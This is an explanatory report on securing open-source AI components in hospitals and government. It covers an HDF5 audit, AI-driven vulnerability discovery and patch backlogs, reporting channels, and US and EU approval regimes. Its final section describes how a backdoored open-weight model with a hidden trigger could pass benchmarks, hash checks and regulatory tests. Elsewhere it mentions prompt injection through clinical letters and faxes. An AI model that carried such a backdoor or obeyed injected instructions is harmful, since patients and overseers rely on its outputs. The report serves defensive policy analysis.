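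Two findings are about files damaged without an attacker. If the disk fills while a program is writing an HDF5 file, the library reports an error but has no defined way to recover the file or mark it as suspect. A crash or power cut at the wrong moment can also leave a file that won't open. Both problems could matter more to a research hospital than an exotic attack, because the hospital may have only one copy of a scan it can't repeat.

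Heber and Pourmal left four further observations unrated:

- Some checks on values read from a file may exist only as assertions, which are developers' tests that a finished build can leave out. A rough estimate puts the number of places to examine at 50 to 100, but that is not a count of flaws.
- The published specification and the library disagree about whether one part of a file is optional.
- Extensions can move data into caches, logs and networks where its owner doesn't expect it.
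- Programs built with different HDF5 options may not be able to read each other's files.

They stress that "unrated" means they lack evidence, not that the risk is low. Many audit summaries leave out this distinction, and a manager who sees only the 14 ratings could easily assume everything else is fine.

### Deadlines and duties in the audit

The rating sets the deadline, regardless of how much work is involved. An operator with a service like Hugging Face's has to stop or isolate the service before it processes another untrusted file, and within 24 hours at most. The deadline is 30 days for findings rated high or with a rating range that extends to high. For moderate findings, it is 90 days or the next supported release, whichever comes first.

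Only operators have a 24-hour duty. The HDF Group has 30 days to find out where affected versions are in use, fix or isolate the affected library and tools, and list the checks that may disappear from finished builds. Operators also have 30 days to prepare for damaged files by setting up a warning before the disk fills, rehearsing recovery and keeping a separate copy of anything they can't recreate.

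Heber runs The HDF Group, so readers may wonder about an audit that assigns its most urgent duty to others. The assignment seems right in the Hugging Face case, where the problem was the service's own access.

The deadlines start only when somebody identifies an affected deployment, so a hospital that never looks for old copies of Keras cannot miss one. Heber and Pourmal try to close this gap by asking for an inventory within 30 days of the roadmap's adoption, but at publication nobody had adopted it. The roadmap has 25 work packages, 12 of them "large", and the audit presents all of them as proposed and unverified.

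The rules for closing a finding are stricter than in many audits. A repair counts only after someone has tested it, and for high and critical findings the tester can't be the person who owns the work, approves the rollout or accepts the remaining risk. Every exception needs an end date, and missed deadlines stay on record as overdue.

Heber and Pourmal state that the audit doesn't certify any release, application, file or deployment as safe, or offer an independent assurance opinion. An operator therefore can't cite the audit as proof that its HDF5 is secure. But it can record which of the 14 scenarios apply to its own systems and what it did about each. That record is much better evidence than a certificate would be, because the danger of HDF5 depends so heavily on how people use it.

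### The AI Cyber Challenge

Heber and Pourmal needed months of expert reading for one library, and a typical AI application depends on hundreds of libraries. Automated searches could cover far more code. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether programs could find and repair flaws without human help. ARPA-H, the corresponding agency for health, joined in March 2024 because hospitals depend on the same open-source software.

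For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code based on real software, which seven teams' programs then searched. Teams scored points for finding flaws, patching them quickly and analysing bug reports correctly. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the programs together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), though any single program may have done less well.

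The programs also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. The teams supplied patches for 11 of them. The success rate for real flaws is unknown because nobody knows how many the code contained. A team's patch doesn't help anyone until the maintainers accept it.

The average cost was about $152 per task. ARPA-H compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. The comparison makes the programs look somewhat better than they were, since the organisers had already prepared each task and had deliberately included a flaw in many of them. Even so, it supports the narrower conclusion that searching code had become cheap. The finalists agreed to publish their programs as open source, and five had done so by the time of the announcement, so any maintainer with a modest budget could try them.

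### Flaws reported after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, used it to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

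The open-source results are easier to check, because Anthropic publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list about open-source security, recorded the figures for reports and patches on 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November on its disclosure dashboard:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
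| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the backlog tripled, since maintainers received about 21 reports a day over those 164 days and patched about three. These reports cover only a fraction of what the models found, because people have to check most findings before reporting them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, confirmed 6,009 of them, and reported 1,862 of those confirmed.

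Some of the unpatched reports may describe flaws that don't exist, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check. But even if a fifth of all the reports were wrong, about 4,070 would remain, and the 629 patches would cover only 15% of them. Recent reports have also had little time to get a patch, and some maintainers repair code without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some repairs.

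Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote in June that something was "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so Anthropic does have a reason for secrecy. In response, it records a fingerprint of each finding in a public ledger. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. A match proves that the company hasn't rewritten the finding, but not that the finding was right.

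Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, with another 245 listed as withdrawn. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

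Severity ratings are the least trustworthy of the reported figures. If a model is reported to have found thousands of "critical" flaws, that number may fall by nearly half once people who know the code have reviewed them. Garrity still considers these models very useful for finding flaws, and the maintainers of widely used programs have published advisories confirming many of the flaws found.

The CVE records Anthropic has published so far all concern conventional software, including runc, which starts containers; Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines; the database PostgreSQL; and DHIS2, a health information platform. Its unpublished records may include flaws in AI-specific software. But a hospital's AI application also runs on containers and databases, so the hospital has to install fixes for them even if it never learns of a flaw in its model or inference server.

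Companies that repair their own code have gone much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the difference is largely because volunteers do most of the repairs in open-source projects and receive the reports from outside. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

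The request to slow down is reasonable, but the flaws would remain, and other people can run capable models on the same public code without telling the maintainers what they find. Finders would use their resources better by sending fewer reports, each with a tested patch. Results from the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that programs can write many of those patches, although someone who understands the project still has to approve them.

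### From a private report to a hospital's server

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in OpenMRS, the open-source record system. The repair reaches a clinic in roughly these steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the project's security group. OpenMRS appoints a manager for it, who finds a developer and drafts the advisory.
2. The developer writes a patch. A tester compares the system's behaviour before and after, and documents the result.
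3. OpenMRS makes a release that contains the patch and updates its own public servers.
4. It emails the organisations on its security mailing list and then publishes the advisory, with a CVE if one is needed.
5. The clinic, or its contractor, tries the release on a copy of its system. It checks that local forms, reports and add-ons still work.
6. The clinic installs the release at a time when staff can manage without the system, and confirms that the old version has gone.

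OpenMRS adds organisations to the mailing list only when they ask. It also commits its security group to at least one major scan for flaws a year.

A defence agency has to do the same work, plus the transfer and checks for any isolated network. In the earlier example of monthly imports, the transfer and checks took about 20 days on average.

Researchers have measured some of these delays, while others are only targets:

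| Stage | Delay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Report to patch | Two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Mythos | Anthropic's figure in May, when 75 of 530 such flaws had a patch |
| Report to patch for a critical flaw in OpenMRS | Up to 90 days | Target |
| Patch to publication of the details | About 45 days | Anthropic's policy, and the usual custom |
| Detection by the operator to complete repair | 43 days | Median in a Verizon survey |

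The two-week average understates how long patching takes because it includes only flaws that have been patched, and in May those were 14% of the serious ones. Flaws that are hard to fix, or that are in projects with nobody available to fix them, are not counted until they are patched.

The last figure is from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers 13,000 organisations in many sectors. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use had been completely repaired, down from 38%. The data predate the surge in AI-discovered flaws, so that surge can't explain the decline. *Security Stagflation*, by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, offers a likelier explanation from the same report, that the median organisation faced about 50%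 more critical flaws than the year before.

If finders keep the details private for 45 days after a patch and the median organisation takes 43 days to install it, about half of organisations will still be unpatched when the details come out. This comparison is rough because the two periods start at different moments. It is also optimistic for open-source software, where anyone can read the patch as soon as it appears and work out what it repairs. The attackers who targeted Langflow apparently worked from the advisory alone.

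Hospitals may learn about flaws more slowly. Many find out from scanners that use the National Vulnerability Database, and NIST, which runs the database, has to process the extra records. Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share warnings about security threats, reported in August in *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) that NIST had asked for advice on a wide range of possible changes to the database in response to AI.

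### Why clinical systems update slowly

Health-ISAC expects that most of its members allow 30 days to repair a flaw. In *Healthcare's 30-day patch policy may already be obsolete*, it argues that AI helps attackers find flaws and build attacks much faster than that. Verizon's median suggests that a typical organisation wouldn't meet even a 30-day limit.

In *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review, May 2026), Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida said hospitals upgrade record systems and other clinical software less often because clinicians need them to stay running. Hospitals also have thin or negative margins, and buying a new security tool takes longer because the supplier must first sign a contract about protecting patient data. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health said some old platforms will never have a patch.

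Medical devices are also hard to patch because a ward can't switch off a monitor that is attached to a patient. Staff need a spare device, a quiet hour or a way to work without the monitor. Health-ISAC's chief executive, Denise Anderson, wants hospitals to plan how they will take devices offline to patch them, according to the organization's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*.

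Updates also need testing before installation because they can make existing files unreadable. HDF5 versions 2.0.0, 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 could not open some files that followed the specification and that older versions had read. Heber and Pourmal describe a separate case in which production files from another program, PureHDF, became unreadable after an upgrade because they contained an error that older HDF5 versions had accepted. A hospital that updated its scan archive without first testing the update on a copy might have been unable to open some scans.

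Several hospitals are nevertheless trying to install repairs faster. Jefferson Health is telling its departments to expect same-day repairs, and UNC Health has warned clinical teams about shorter notice for maintenance. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland expects code changes every night, which would need automated tests. Automated testing is the most important of these measures, because installing repairs faster without also testing them faster would replace one risk to patients with another.

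For systems that can't change quickly, Stanton recommends separating networks so that an intruder in one old system can't reach the rest, and practising how to work during an outage. Scott Dresen of Corewell Health plans on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. These measures don't remove a flaw as a patch would, but they work even against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

The health sector had little part in the early work on Mythos. Edathumparampil noted that hospitals and health software vendors appeared to be absent from the list of Glasswing partners. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), written with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, predicted in May that similar tools would be widespread by mid-to-late 2026. According to Healthcare Dive, the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that sets standards, has since brought together nearly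 100 leaders from hospitals, insurers and industry. They plan to publish a risk assessment tool and defence guides by the end of the year.

### Who pays for the repairs

The AI Cyber Challenge paid its three best teams $8.5 million. ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the technology to use, and three AI companies each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. Anthropic pays six security firms to check the flaws its models find. Most of this money pays for finding flaws. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to fix them, and each hospital pays its own staff or a contractor to install the fixes.

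Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, become harder to run when flaws are easier to report but no easier to fix. The Center for Internet Security blames backlogs for the closure of two programmes, one run by the maintainers of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, and the other by the bounty company HackerOne. If anybody can produce a plausible report with an AI model, a reward attracts more reports than a few volunteers can read.

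The US National Science Foundation funds some of this work through its Safe-OSE programme (Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems). NSF gave the first eight projects up to $1.5 million each for up to two years, or at most $12 million in all. They include HDF5, OpenMRS and open-source cloud software. Another, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, looks for code changes that don't match their descriptions, which could help catch attackers who are willing to wait, like those Amazon's staff described.

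The HDF5 project has produced the most as of late 2026. The grant paid for the audit, and in February the HDF Group announced bills of materials for its releases. Heber and Pourmal list no proposed measure as adopted or effective, so the project has not yet shown that the audit made HDF5 safer. They also had no cost estimate for the 25 work packages. Twelve of the packages are large, so the grant probably won't cover them all, and the audit sets out which work to fund first if money is short.

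For OpenMRS, Regenstrief Institute's *Regenstrief researcher leads national effort to strengthen security of global health records* (2025) lists three plans for the $1.5 million: training and certification for contributors, a way to score code changes for risk, and a formal bug bounty. OpenMRS has so far published mostly organisational measures. It has documented who handles a report and formed a volunteer "security squad", whose meeting schedule was undecided in the published document. Clear roles are useful in a project with contributors in many countries, but they don't themselves fix flaws.

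OpenMRS doesn't yet pay for reports of flaws. If it starts a bounty before it has people to process the reports, they may overwhelm its volunteers, as happened at cURL. Training developers and scoring code changes for risk should come first, since both reduce the number of flaws that reach a release.

Less is known about the cloud project, which Indiana University also leads, than about the other two. NSF says it aims to use AI to manage vulnerabilities in open-source cloud software, but the announcement doesn't identify the software or give any results. The project could be the most useful of the three for operators, because maintainers now lack time to decide which of thousands of reports matter.

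All three grants last at most two years, but the software will need repairs for as long as anyone uses it. Hospitals that rely on these components do not have to contribute. A hospital group could fund part of a maintainer's time for a fraction of what a breach would cost, but each group benefits whether or not it contributes, so most will probably leave others to pay.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

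This process works much better for flaws in programs than for a model that follows an instruction hidden in a clinic's letter. A doctor who notices the problem may not know whether to tell the hospital, the maker of the application or the developer of the model. Other products built on the same model may also have the same weakness.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a reporting system for such cases that researchers at the university's Software Engineering Institute helped to build. Anyone can fill in a form on its website, which turns the answers into a standard report that computers can read. The person reporting then chooses who receives it, such as the model's developer, a site that hosts models, a government agency, a public database of incidents or the institute.

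Reports sent to the institute go into VINCE, the system its CERT Coordination Center already uses to coordinate the disclosure of ordinary software flaws. Staff from the center and the institute's AI security team review each report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also issue a CVE and a public notice.

Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute and advised the project, says a person who reports a flaw usually tells one vendor and doesn't check whether other vendors' products have it too. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because one model may be inside dozens of products and its developer often has no list of who downloaded it. A public notice may be the only way to reach a hospital that runs its own copy.

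The system can't supply the fix. Hospitals would have to test a retrained model from scratch, and it may still follow a differently worded instruction, so it may be better to change the application around it. The report of the flaw would then have to reach the people who maintain that application, who in many hospitals are the hospital's own staff.

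## Approval rules in the three sectors

A hospital or agency never fixes every flaw in its record assistant, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As of late 2026, most binding rules cover patient data and computer systems in general, and most rules written specifically for AI are voluntary or still in draft.

### A hospital under HIPAA

If a US hospital installs the record assistant on its own server, the legally binding HIPAA Security Rule applies because the assistant handles electronic patient data. The rule has no special provisions for AI or open-source software. The hospital has to analyse the risks to its patient data, control access, keep audit records, name an official responsible for security and re-evaluate its safeguards periodically. No government office approves the assistant in advance. The hospital approves its own risk analysis, and the federal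 health department's Office for Civil Rights typically reads it only after a breach or a complaint.

Some of the rule's detailed measures are "required" and others "addressable". A hospital can replace an addressable measure, such as encrypting stored records, if it documents why an alternative is reasonable. In January 2025 the department proposed to end this distinction and make every measure mandatory. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* (2026) lists other proposed duties:

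- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
- vulnerability scans at least every six months
- a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, at least once a year
- a yearly audit of compliance with the rule
- written confirmation every 12 months that outside companies handling patient data have certain safeguards in place

This is still a proposal. The government now forecasts a final rule in July 2027, 14 months later than it previously forecast. In November 2026 the department finalised a major revision of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which mainly concerns patients' access to their records and leaves the Security Rule unchanged. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) corrects some people's description of the revision as a security update.

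The proposed inventory would help secure the record assistant, since a hospital that has to list its software is more likely to know that it runs vLLM and LiteLLM. A penetration test could find an inference server with no login. Neither would show whether the model gives safe answers.

### No vendor to sign the agreement

Under HIPAA, a company that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf is a business associate. The hospital must have a business associate agreement with the company, in which the company promises to protect the data and report breaches. A company that hosts a language model and receives patient records in prompts must therefore sign one.

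When a hospital runs downloaded Qwen3 weights on its own server, the model's developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, receives no patient data. Alibaba is not a business associate, so the hospital doesn't need an agreement with it. The same is true of the volunteers who write vLLM. But a cloud provider that stores the hospital's records is a business associate, and so is a contractor whose staff can read them while maintaining the assistant.

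Without a vendor, a hospital has nobody who must report problems to it or share their cost. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) warns that open-source models usually come without warranties, support or a promise to cover losses, which leaves the organisation fully responsible for security and validation. When AI contributes to a patient's injury, the hospital, the vendor, the doctor or some combination of them may be liable, but with a self-hosted open-weight model there may be no vendor to sue. The council also tells hospitals to check whether their cyber and malpractice insurance excludes claims involving AI.

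Hospitals that do have such agreements will have to amend them because of the new Privacy Rule. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026) gives January 18, 2028 as the deadline for amending older agreements that have not been renewed or changed sooner. If the revised Security Rule arrives on schedule, a hospital might be able to cover both rules in one amendment, though the article calls this speculative. The extra time would also let a hospital add terms about AI, such as whether a vendor may train models on its patients' records.

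### When the assistant is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians, provided it doesn't analyse medical images such as scans and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An assistant that finds an allergy in a letter and links to the letter probably falls within this exclusion.

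Devices that connect to the internet must meet cybersecurity requirements to get FDA approval. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the manufacturer to submit a plan for finding and handling flaws, provide patches, and supply a bill of materials that includes open-source components. The council's guide mistakenly attributes this section to HIPAA.

A manufacturer may build a medical device from open-source components, but it is responsible for them. In its guidance, the FDA asks how well each component is supported and when that support ends, which can be hard to answer for a package that volunteers maintain. If the manufacturer can't answer, it has to explain why and show how it will manage the risk.

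The FDA also expects evidence that the device works for its intended use. After approval, a manufacturer normally needs a new review for a significant change, but the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance, which describes the changes the manufacturer may make to the model and how it will test them. The council advises hospitals to ask whether a vendor has such a plan and what it covers, because otherwise they may not know which updates the FDA has considered.

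The FDA mostly deals with companies that sell devices, and its role is less clear when a hospital assembles a tool for its own patients. Saint-Luc's position was clearer because EU law has rules for devices that hospitals make in-house.

### The health sector's own guides

The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a government-recognised industry body whose cybersecurity group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, insurers and device makers. It published two guides to AI security in 2026. It issued the April guide because many health organisations have incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors and can't see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors and open-source projects (Health Sector Coordinating Council, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity*, 2026).

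The later guide, on governance, covers more of what a hospital would need to approve its own assistant. It uses "must" for baseline requirements, but its disclaimer makes the whole guide optional, and each hospital has to turn the "musts" into its own rules. The health department has endorsed both guides as a starting point. In *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), the department's preparedness office, ASPR, also recommends its own voluntary cybersecurity goals, including multi-factor login, inventories, prompt patching and incident plans.

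Under the governance guide, the record assistant would go through roughly these steps:

1. A department that wants the assistant writes down its purpose, the data it uses and how much it can do without human approval. Staff give it a preliminary risk level.
2. The hospital adds it to its inventory and maps what it depends on, from the base model to the machine that runs it.
3. The privacy officer's team assesses how the assistant handles patient data, and the security team checks the model file's hash and the records of its origin.
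4. Clinicians try the assistant on representative cases and practise working without it.
5. For a high-risk system, testers attack the assistant to see whether they can extract patient data, inject instructions or obtain harmful recommendations. They repeat this after major changes and at least once a year.
6. A committee with clinical, security and privacy members approves the assistant, and staff prepare a way to return to the previous version.

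A hospital with fewer than 200 beds can give the committee's job to an existing group, such as its patient safety committee. The council recommends that hospitals with 500 or more beds have a separate committee that reports to the board. When clinicians want the assistant but security staff object, the committee must reject it if an unresolved flaw could endanger patients, whatever the clinical benefit. The committee can accept lesser risks in writing, with temporary protections and a date for the repair.

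This is a sensible order of priorities, and it makes a named group responsible for a decision that a busy department might otherwise make alone. The guide is also realistic about prompt injection. It lists faxes, PDFs, outside records and patients' messages as ways in, and a letter to the record assistant would take that route. However, one of its "must" controls is separating instructions from data, which current models can't do reliably.

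The guide's advice on open-source models covers provenance, maintenance, missing contracts, tampering and slow patches. It also warns that an organisation could lose intellectual property that staff enter into an open-source model. This is a real risk with a public chatbot, but a hospital that runs the model on its own server should be concerned about its logs and outgoing connections instead.

### A federal agency on an approved cloud

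Suppose a US government clinic runs the assistant on a rented cloud. The clinic's agency needs a FedRAMP-authorised provider, and a senior agency official also has to sign an authority to operate for the assistant itself. The agency can reuse the evidence about the cloud service from the FedRAMP authorisation, so it doesn't have to examine the provider again.

FedRAMP is changing how it gathers this evidence. Under the older process, a provider described several hundred security controls in long documents and usually needed a sponsoring agency. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, first on services whose failure would do little harm, then on moderate-risk ones. The redesign replaces much of the written description with measurable indicators, many of which software can check. It also lets providers apply without a sponsor.

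Automatic checks are better than written descriptions of how a provider patches its servers, which can be out of date by the time anyone reads them. But the checks cover only the provider's service. If the agency rents a bare virtual machine and installs vLLM and Qwen3, the agency itself has to assess the inference server, the weights, the document converter and the chat page.

If the agency instead sends prompts to a model hosted by an authorised provider, the model service may be inside the boundary that FedRAMP assessed. The agency then has less to examine, but it should confirm that the authorisation covers that particular service, because a provider can add AI products faster than assessors can review them. FedRAMP does not establish in either case that the model gives correct medical answers.

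The closest thing to a test of the model comes from a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, which told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. An assistant whose answers strongly influence treatment could well count as high-impact. The memorandum leaves the design of the tests largely to the agency.

### A defence network

On a defence network, the assistant goes through the Pentagon's risk management process like any other information system. Staff rate how much harm a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and select security controls to match. They put the controls in place, and assessors check them. The evidence goes to an authorising official, who decides whether the system can run.

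The official who decides whether to grant an authority to operate receives a security plan, the assessors' report and a list of unrepaired weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can attach conditions, such as keeping the AI assistant away from some kinds of document, and can withdraw the authority. The official who signs accepts the remaining risk for the department and is answerable to superiors, but signing doesn't give the department a claim against whoever published the model's weights. A contractor that builds the assistant is answerable under its contract.

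Cloud services for defence need a further approval because the Pentagon has its own security levels on top of FedRAMP, with stricter rules for sensitive and classified data. An isolated network that the Pentagon runs itself may have no cloud provider to assess, and all the evidence then has to come from the people who built the system.

The Pentagon issued an AI tailoring guide for this process in 2025. It explains how to apply existing security controls to AI systems, including their data and models, throughout their life. The guide is for the people who prepare and sign approvals, and is not a test that models pass or fail. In September 2025 the department also announced a new approach to cyber risk, with more automation and continuous monitoring, because its officials considered the old process too dependent on checklists and occasional reviews.

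Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to set a department-wide policy on securing AI, covering threats such as tampered models, prompt injection, supply chain attacks and files that can run code when loaded. The policy was due by mid-June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that the department buys, including model weights, and lists data poisoning as a supply chain risk. Another provision requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

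These sections legally bind the department, and they affect a team installing the assistant only through the policies, contract clauses and checks that the Pentagon writes. Their practical effect therefore depends on details such as whether an assessor must run a particular test or only confirm that the builders considered poisoning.

The department's leaders also want faster approvals. A strategy memorandum of January 2026 set a goal of making new models available to the department within 30 days of their public release. That could reduce the use of old models with known weaknesses, but it leaves little time to test for hidden behaviour. The wait for a transfer to an isolated network could easily take up much of those 30 days.

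### NIST's unfinished overlays

US agencies and the Pentagon choose their security controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a shared catalogue written for computer systems in general. NIST is preparing overlays to adapt it to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines an overlay as a way of customising the controls for a particular technology or setting. An overlay can select controls, reword them, add guidance or fill in details such as how often to scan.

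For example, the catalogue already requires least privilege, meaning each user or program gets only the access it needs. In a discussion draft, NIST (2026) suggests giving the programs that train, run and monitor a model separate identities, and limiting each to specific datasets, model files and machines. Under this approach, the record assistant's inference server could read the weights but not the patient database, and its monitoring program could read the logs but not change the weights.

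Other controls in the draft also affect open components. Staff would include machine-learning libraries and model files in the system's recorded configuration, and scan for vulnerabilities after significant changes to the model. NIST also proposes to include controls on the provenance and authenticity of components, though the draft doesn't yet explain how to apply them to a downloaded model.

That draft covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. Its two examples are predicting equipment failure and screening job applicants. The record assistant would fall under the planned volume on generative AI, and an agent that can change files would fall under the one on agents. All the overlays are written for organisations that already have a security programme and a moderate level of controls, which a small clinic probably doesn't have.

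NIST planned to publish the first full drafts between April and June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources. On 20 October 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2026), still offered only the January outline for download. The new name follows a September executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hasn't changed its older documents, so a search for the guidance needs to include both terms.

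NIST doesn't require organisations to use the overlays. Once they are finished, however, an authorising official could make one a condition of approval, and assessors could then check a system against a shared list of controls.

### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, so it applies more directly to the companies that sell components of the assistant than to the hospital that runs it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw or incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the act's other duties, such as keeping a bill of materials and providing security updates, start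 in December 2027.

The act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It treats open-source software stewards as a category between volunteers and manufacturers. These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They also have some reporting duties, limited to the extent of their own involvement, but regulators can't fine them for breaking the act.

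The lighter treatment is reasonable because fines could discourage foundations from supporting software that they give away. It also leaves the company that puts the software into a commercial product responsible for checking it. That company earns money from the product and can choose another component if it isn't satisfied with what it finds.

The act doesn't cover Saint-Luc's assistant, because a hospital that builds a tool for itself isn't selling a product. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and products made exclusively for national security or defence. It is less clear how the act would apply to free model weights from a company that earns money from related services. Saint-Luc could still benefit indirectly, because a company that sells it a gateway or a document converter now has to report an attack on that product within a day.

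### The regimes side by side

| Rule and status | Open components | Required records | Testing of the model itself | Continuing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule: law | No separate treatment | Risk analysis, policies, audit records | None specified | Periodic evaluation |
| HIPAA revision: proposal, forecast for July 2027 | No separate treatment | Adds a technology inventory and network map | None specified | Scans every six months; yearly penetration test and audit |
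| FDA device rules: law, with guidance | The manufacturer lists them and answers for them | Bill of materials; plan for handling flaws | Evidence that the device works for its intended use | Patches; reports of harm |
| Health sector council's guide: voluntary | Questions about origin, upkeep and tampering | Inventory, validation report, version history | Clinical validation; attacks by testers if high-risk | Performance monitoring; repeated testing |
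| FedRAMP: law for cloud services | Provider answers for those in its own service | Evidence about the provider's controls | None for a model that the agency installs | Provider's regular evidence |
| Defence risk process: department policy | Assessed with the rest of the system | Security plan, assessment report, list of weaknesses | Depends on the controls and the official's conditions | Continuous monitoring |
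| Fiscal 2026 defence act: law, applied through Pentagon policies | Framework includes acquired model weights | Depends on the resulting policies | Depends on the resulting policies | Depends on the resulting policies |
| NIST overlays: discussion draft, voluntary | Proposed controls on provenance and authenticity | Recorded configuration, including model files | Minimum quality scores that the organisation sets | Automated monitoring, including for poisoning |
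| Cyber Resilience Act: law, partly in force | Lighter duties for stewards | Bill of materials, from December 2027 | None specific to models | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents |

An operator may fall under more than one of these sets of rules. A military hospital, for example, might have to satisfy both HIPAA and the Pentagon's approval process for the same AI assistant. It could use one inventory and one set of test results for both, as long as someone checks where the requirements differ.

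### Would any of them catch a poisoned model?

In the example from the section on signing, a developer unknowingly signs a model with a backdoor. The signature is valid, and nothing looks wrong until a letter contains the trigger.

A hospital might mention the possibility of a backdoor in the model in its HIPAA risk analysis, but the rule doesn't prescribe a test for one. The proposed scans and penetration tests mainly detect software flaws and unsecured access points, and the model has neither. FedRAMP wouldn't cover a model that an agency installed itself. The Cyber Resilience Act could at most require a manufacturer to report the backdoor after discovering that somebody had used it.

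The FDA's process requires more evidence about the model's answers. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also names data poisoning as a threat that manufacturers should consider. However, a model poisoned to respond to a hidden trigger could still produce excellent results, because tests on ordinary patients wouldn't contain the trigger. The FDA would be more likely to catch poisoning that works without a trigger, such as false information about one drug, if the test cases happened to cover that drug.

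NIST's draft has the same weakness. Under its quality control, organisations shouldn't deploy a model that misses the minimum scores they have set. But a backdoor barely changed Pythia's scores on standard tests, so the poisoned model would almost certainly meet such a threshold. The draft also mentions automated tools that identify attempts to poison a model. These tools monitor training data, so they could help an agency that trains its own model, but not one that downloads a model a developer has already trained.

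The health sector council's guide comes closest to addressing the risk of poisoned models. Its list for open-source models includes poisoning, and it recommends verifying hashes and provenance. But a hash check can't reveal poisoning that happened before release, and most developers don't publish the training data that the guide would have a hospital examine. Testers have to try attacks that include prompt injection, jailbreaks and data extraction, but they don't have to search for hidden triggers.

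Among the binding rules, the defence act has the most potential because Congress explicitly told the Pentagon to deal with tampered models and data poisoning. A policy could satisfy that instruction with supplier questionnaires and file checks, which would miss this backdoor. It could instead require a trigger scan of every open-weight model, though a scan can also miss a backdoor.

None of these rules clearly requires a check that would catch the poisoned model. Even so, an authorising official or hospital committee can make a scan a condition of approval and limit what the assistant can do in case the scan is wrong. They would need to treat a clean scan as weak evidence, since a signed approval can easily make it look stronger than it is.

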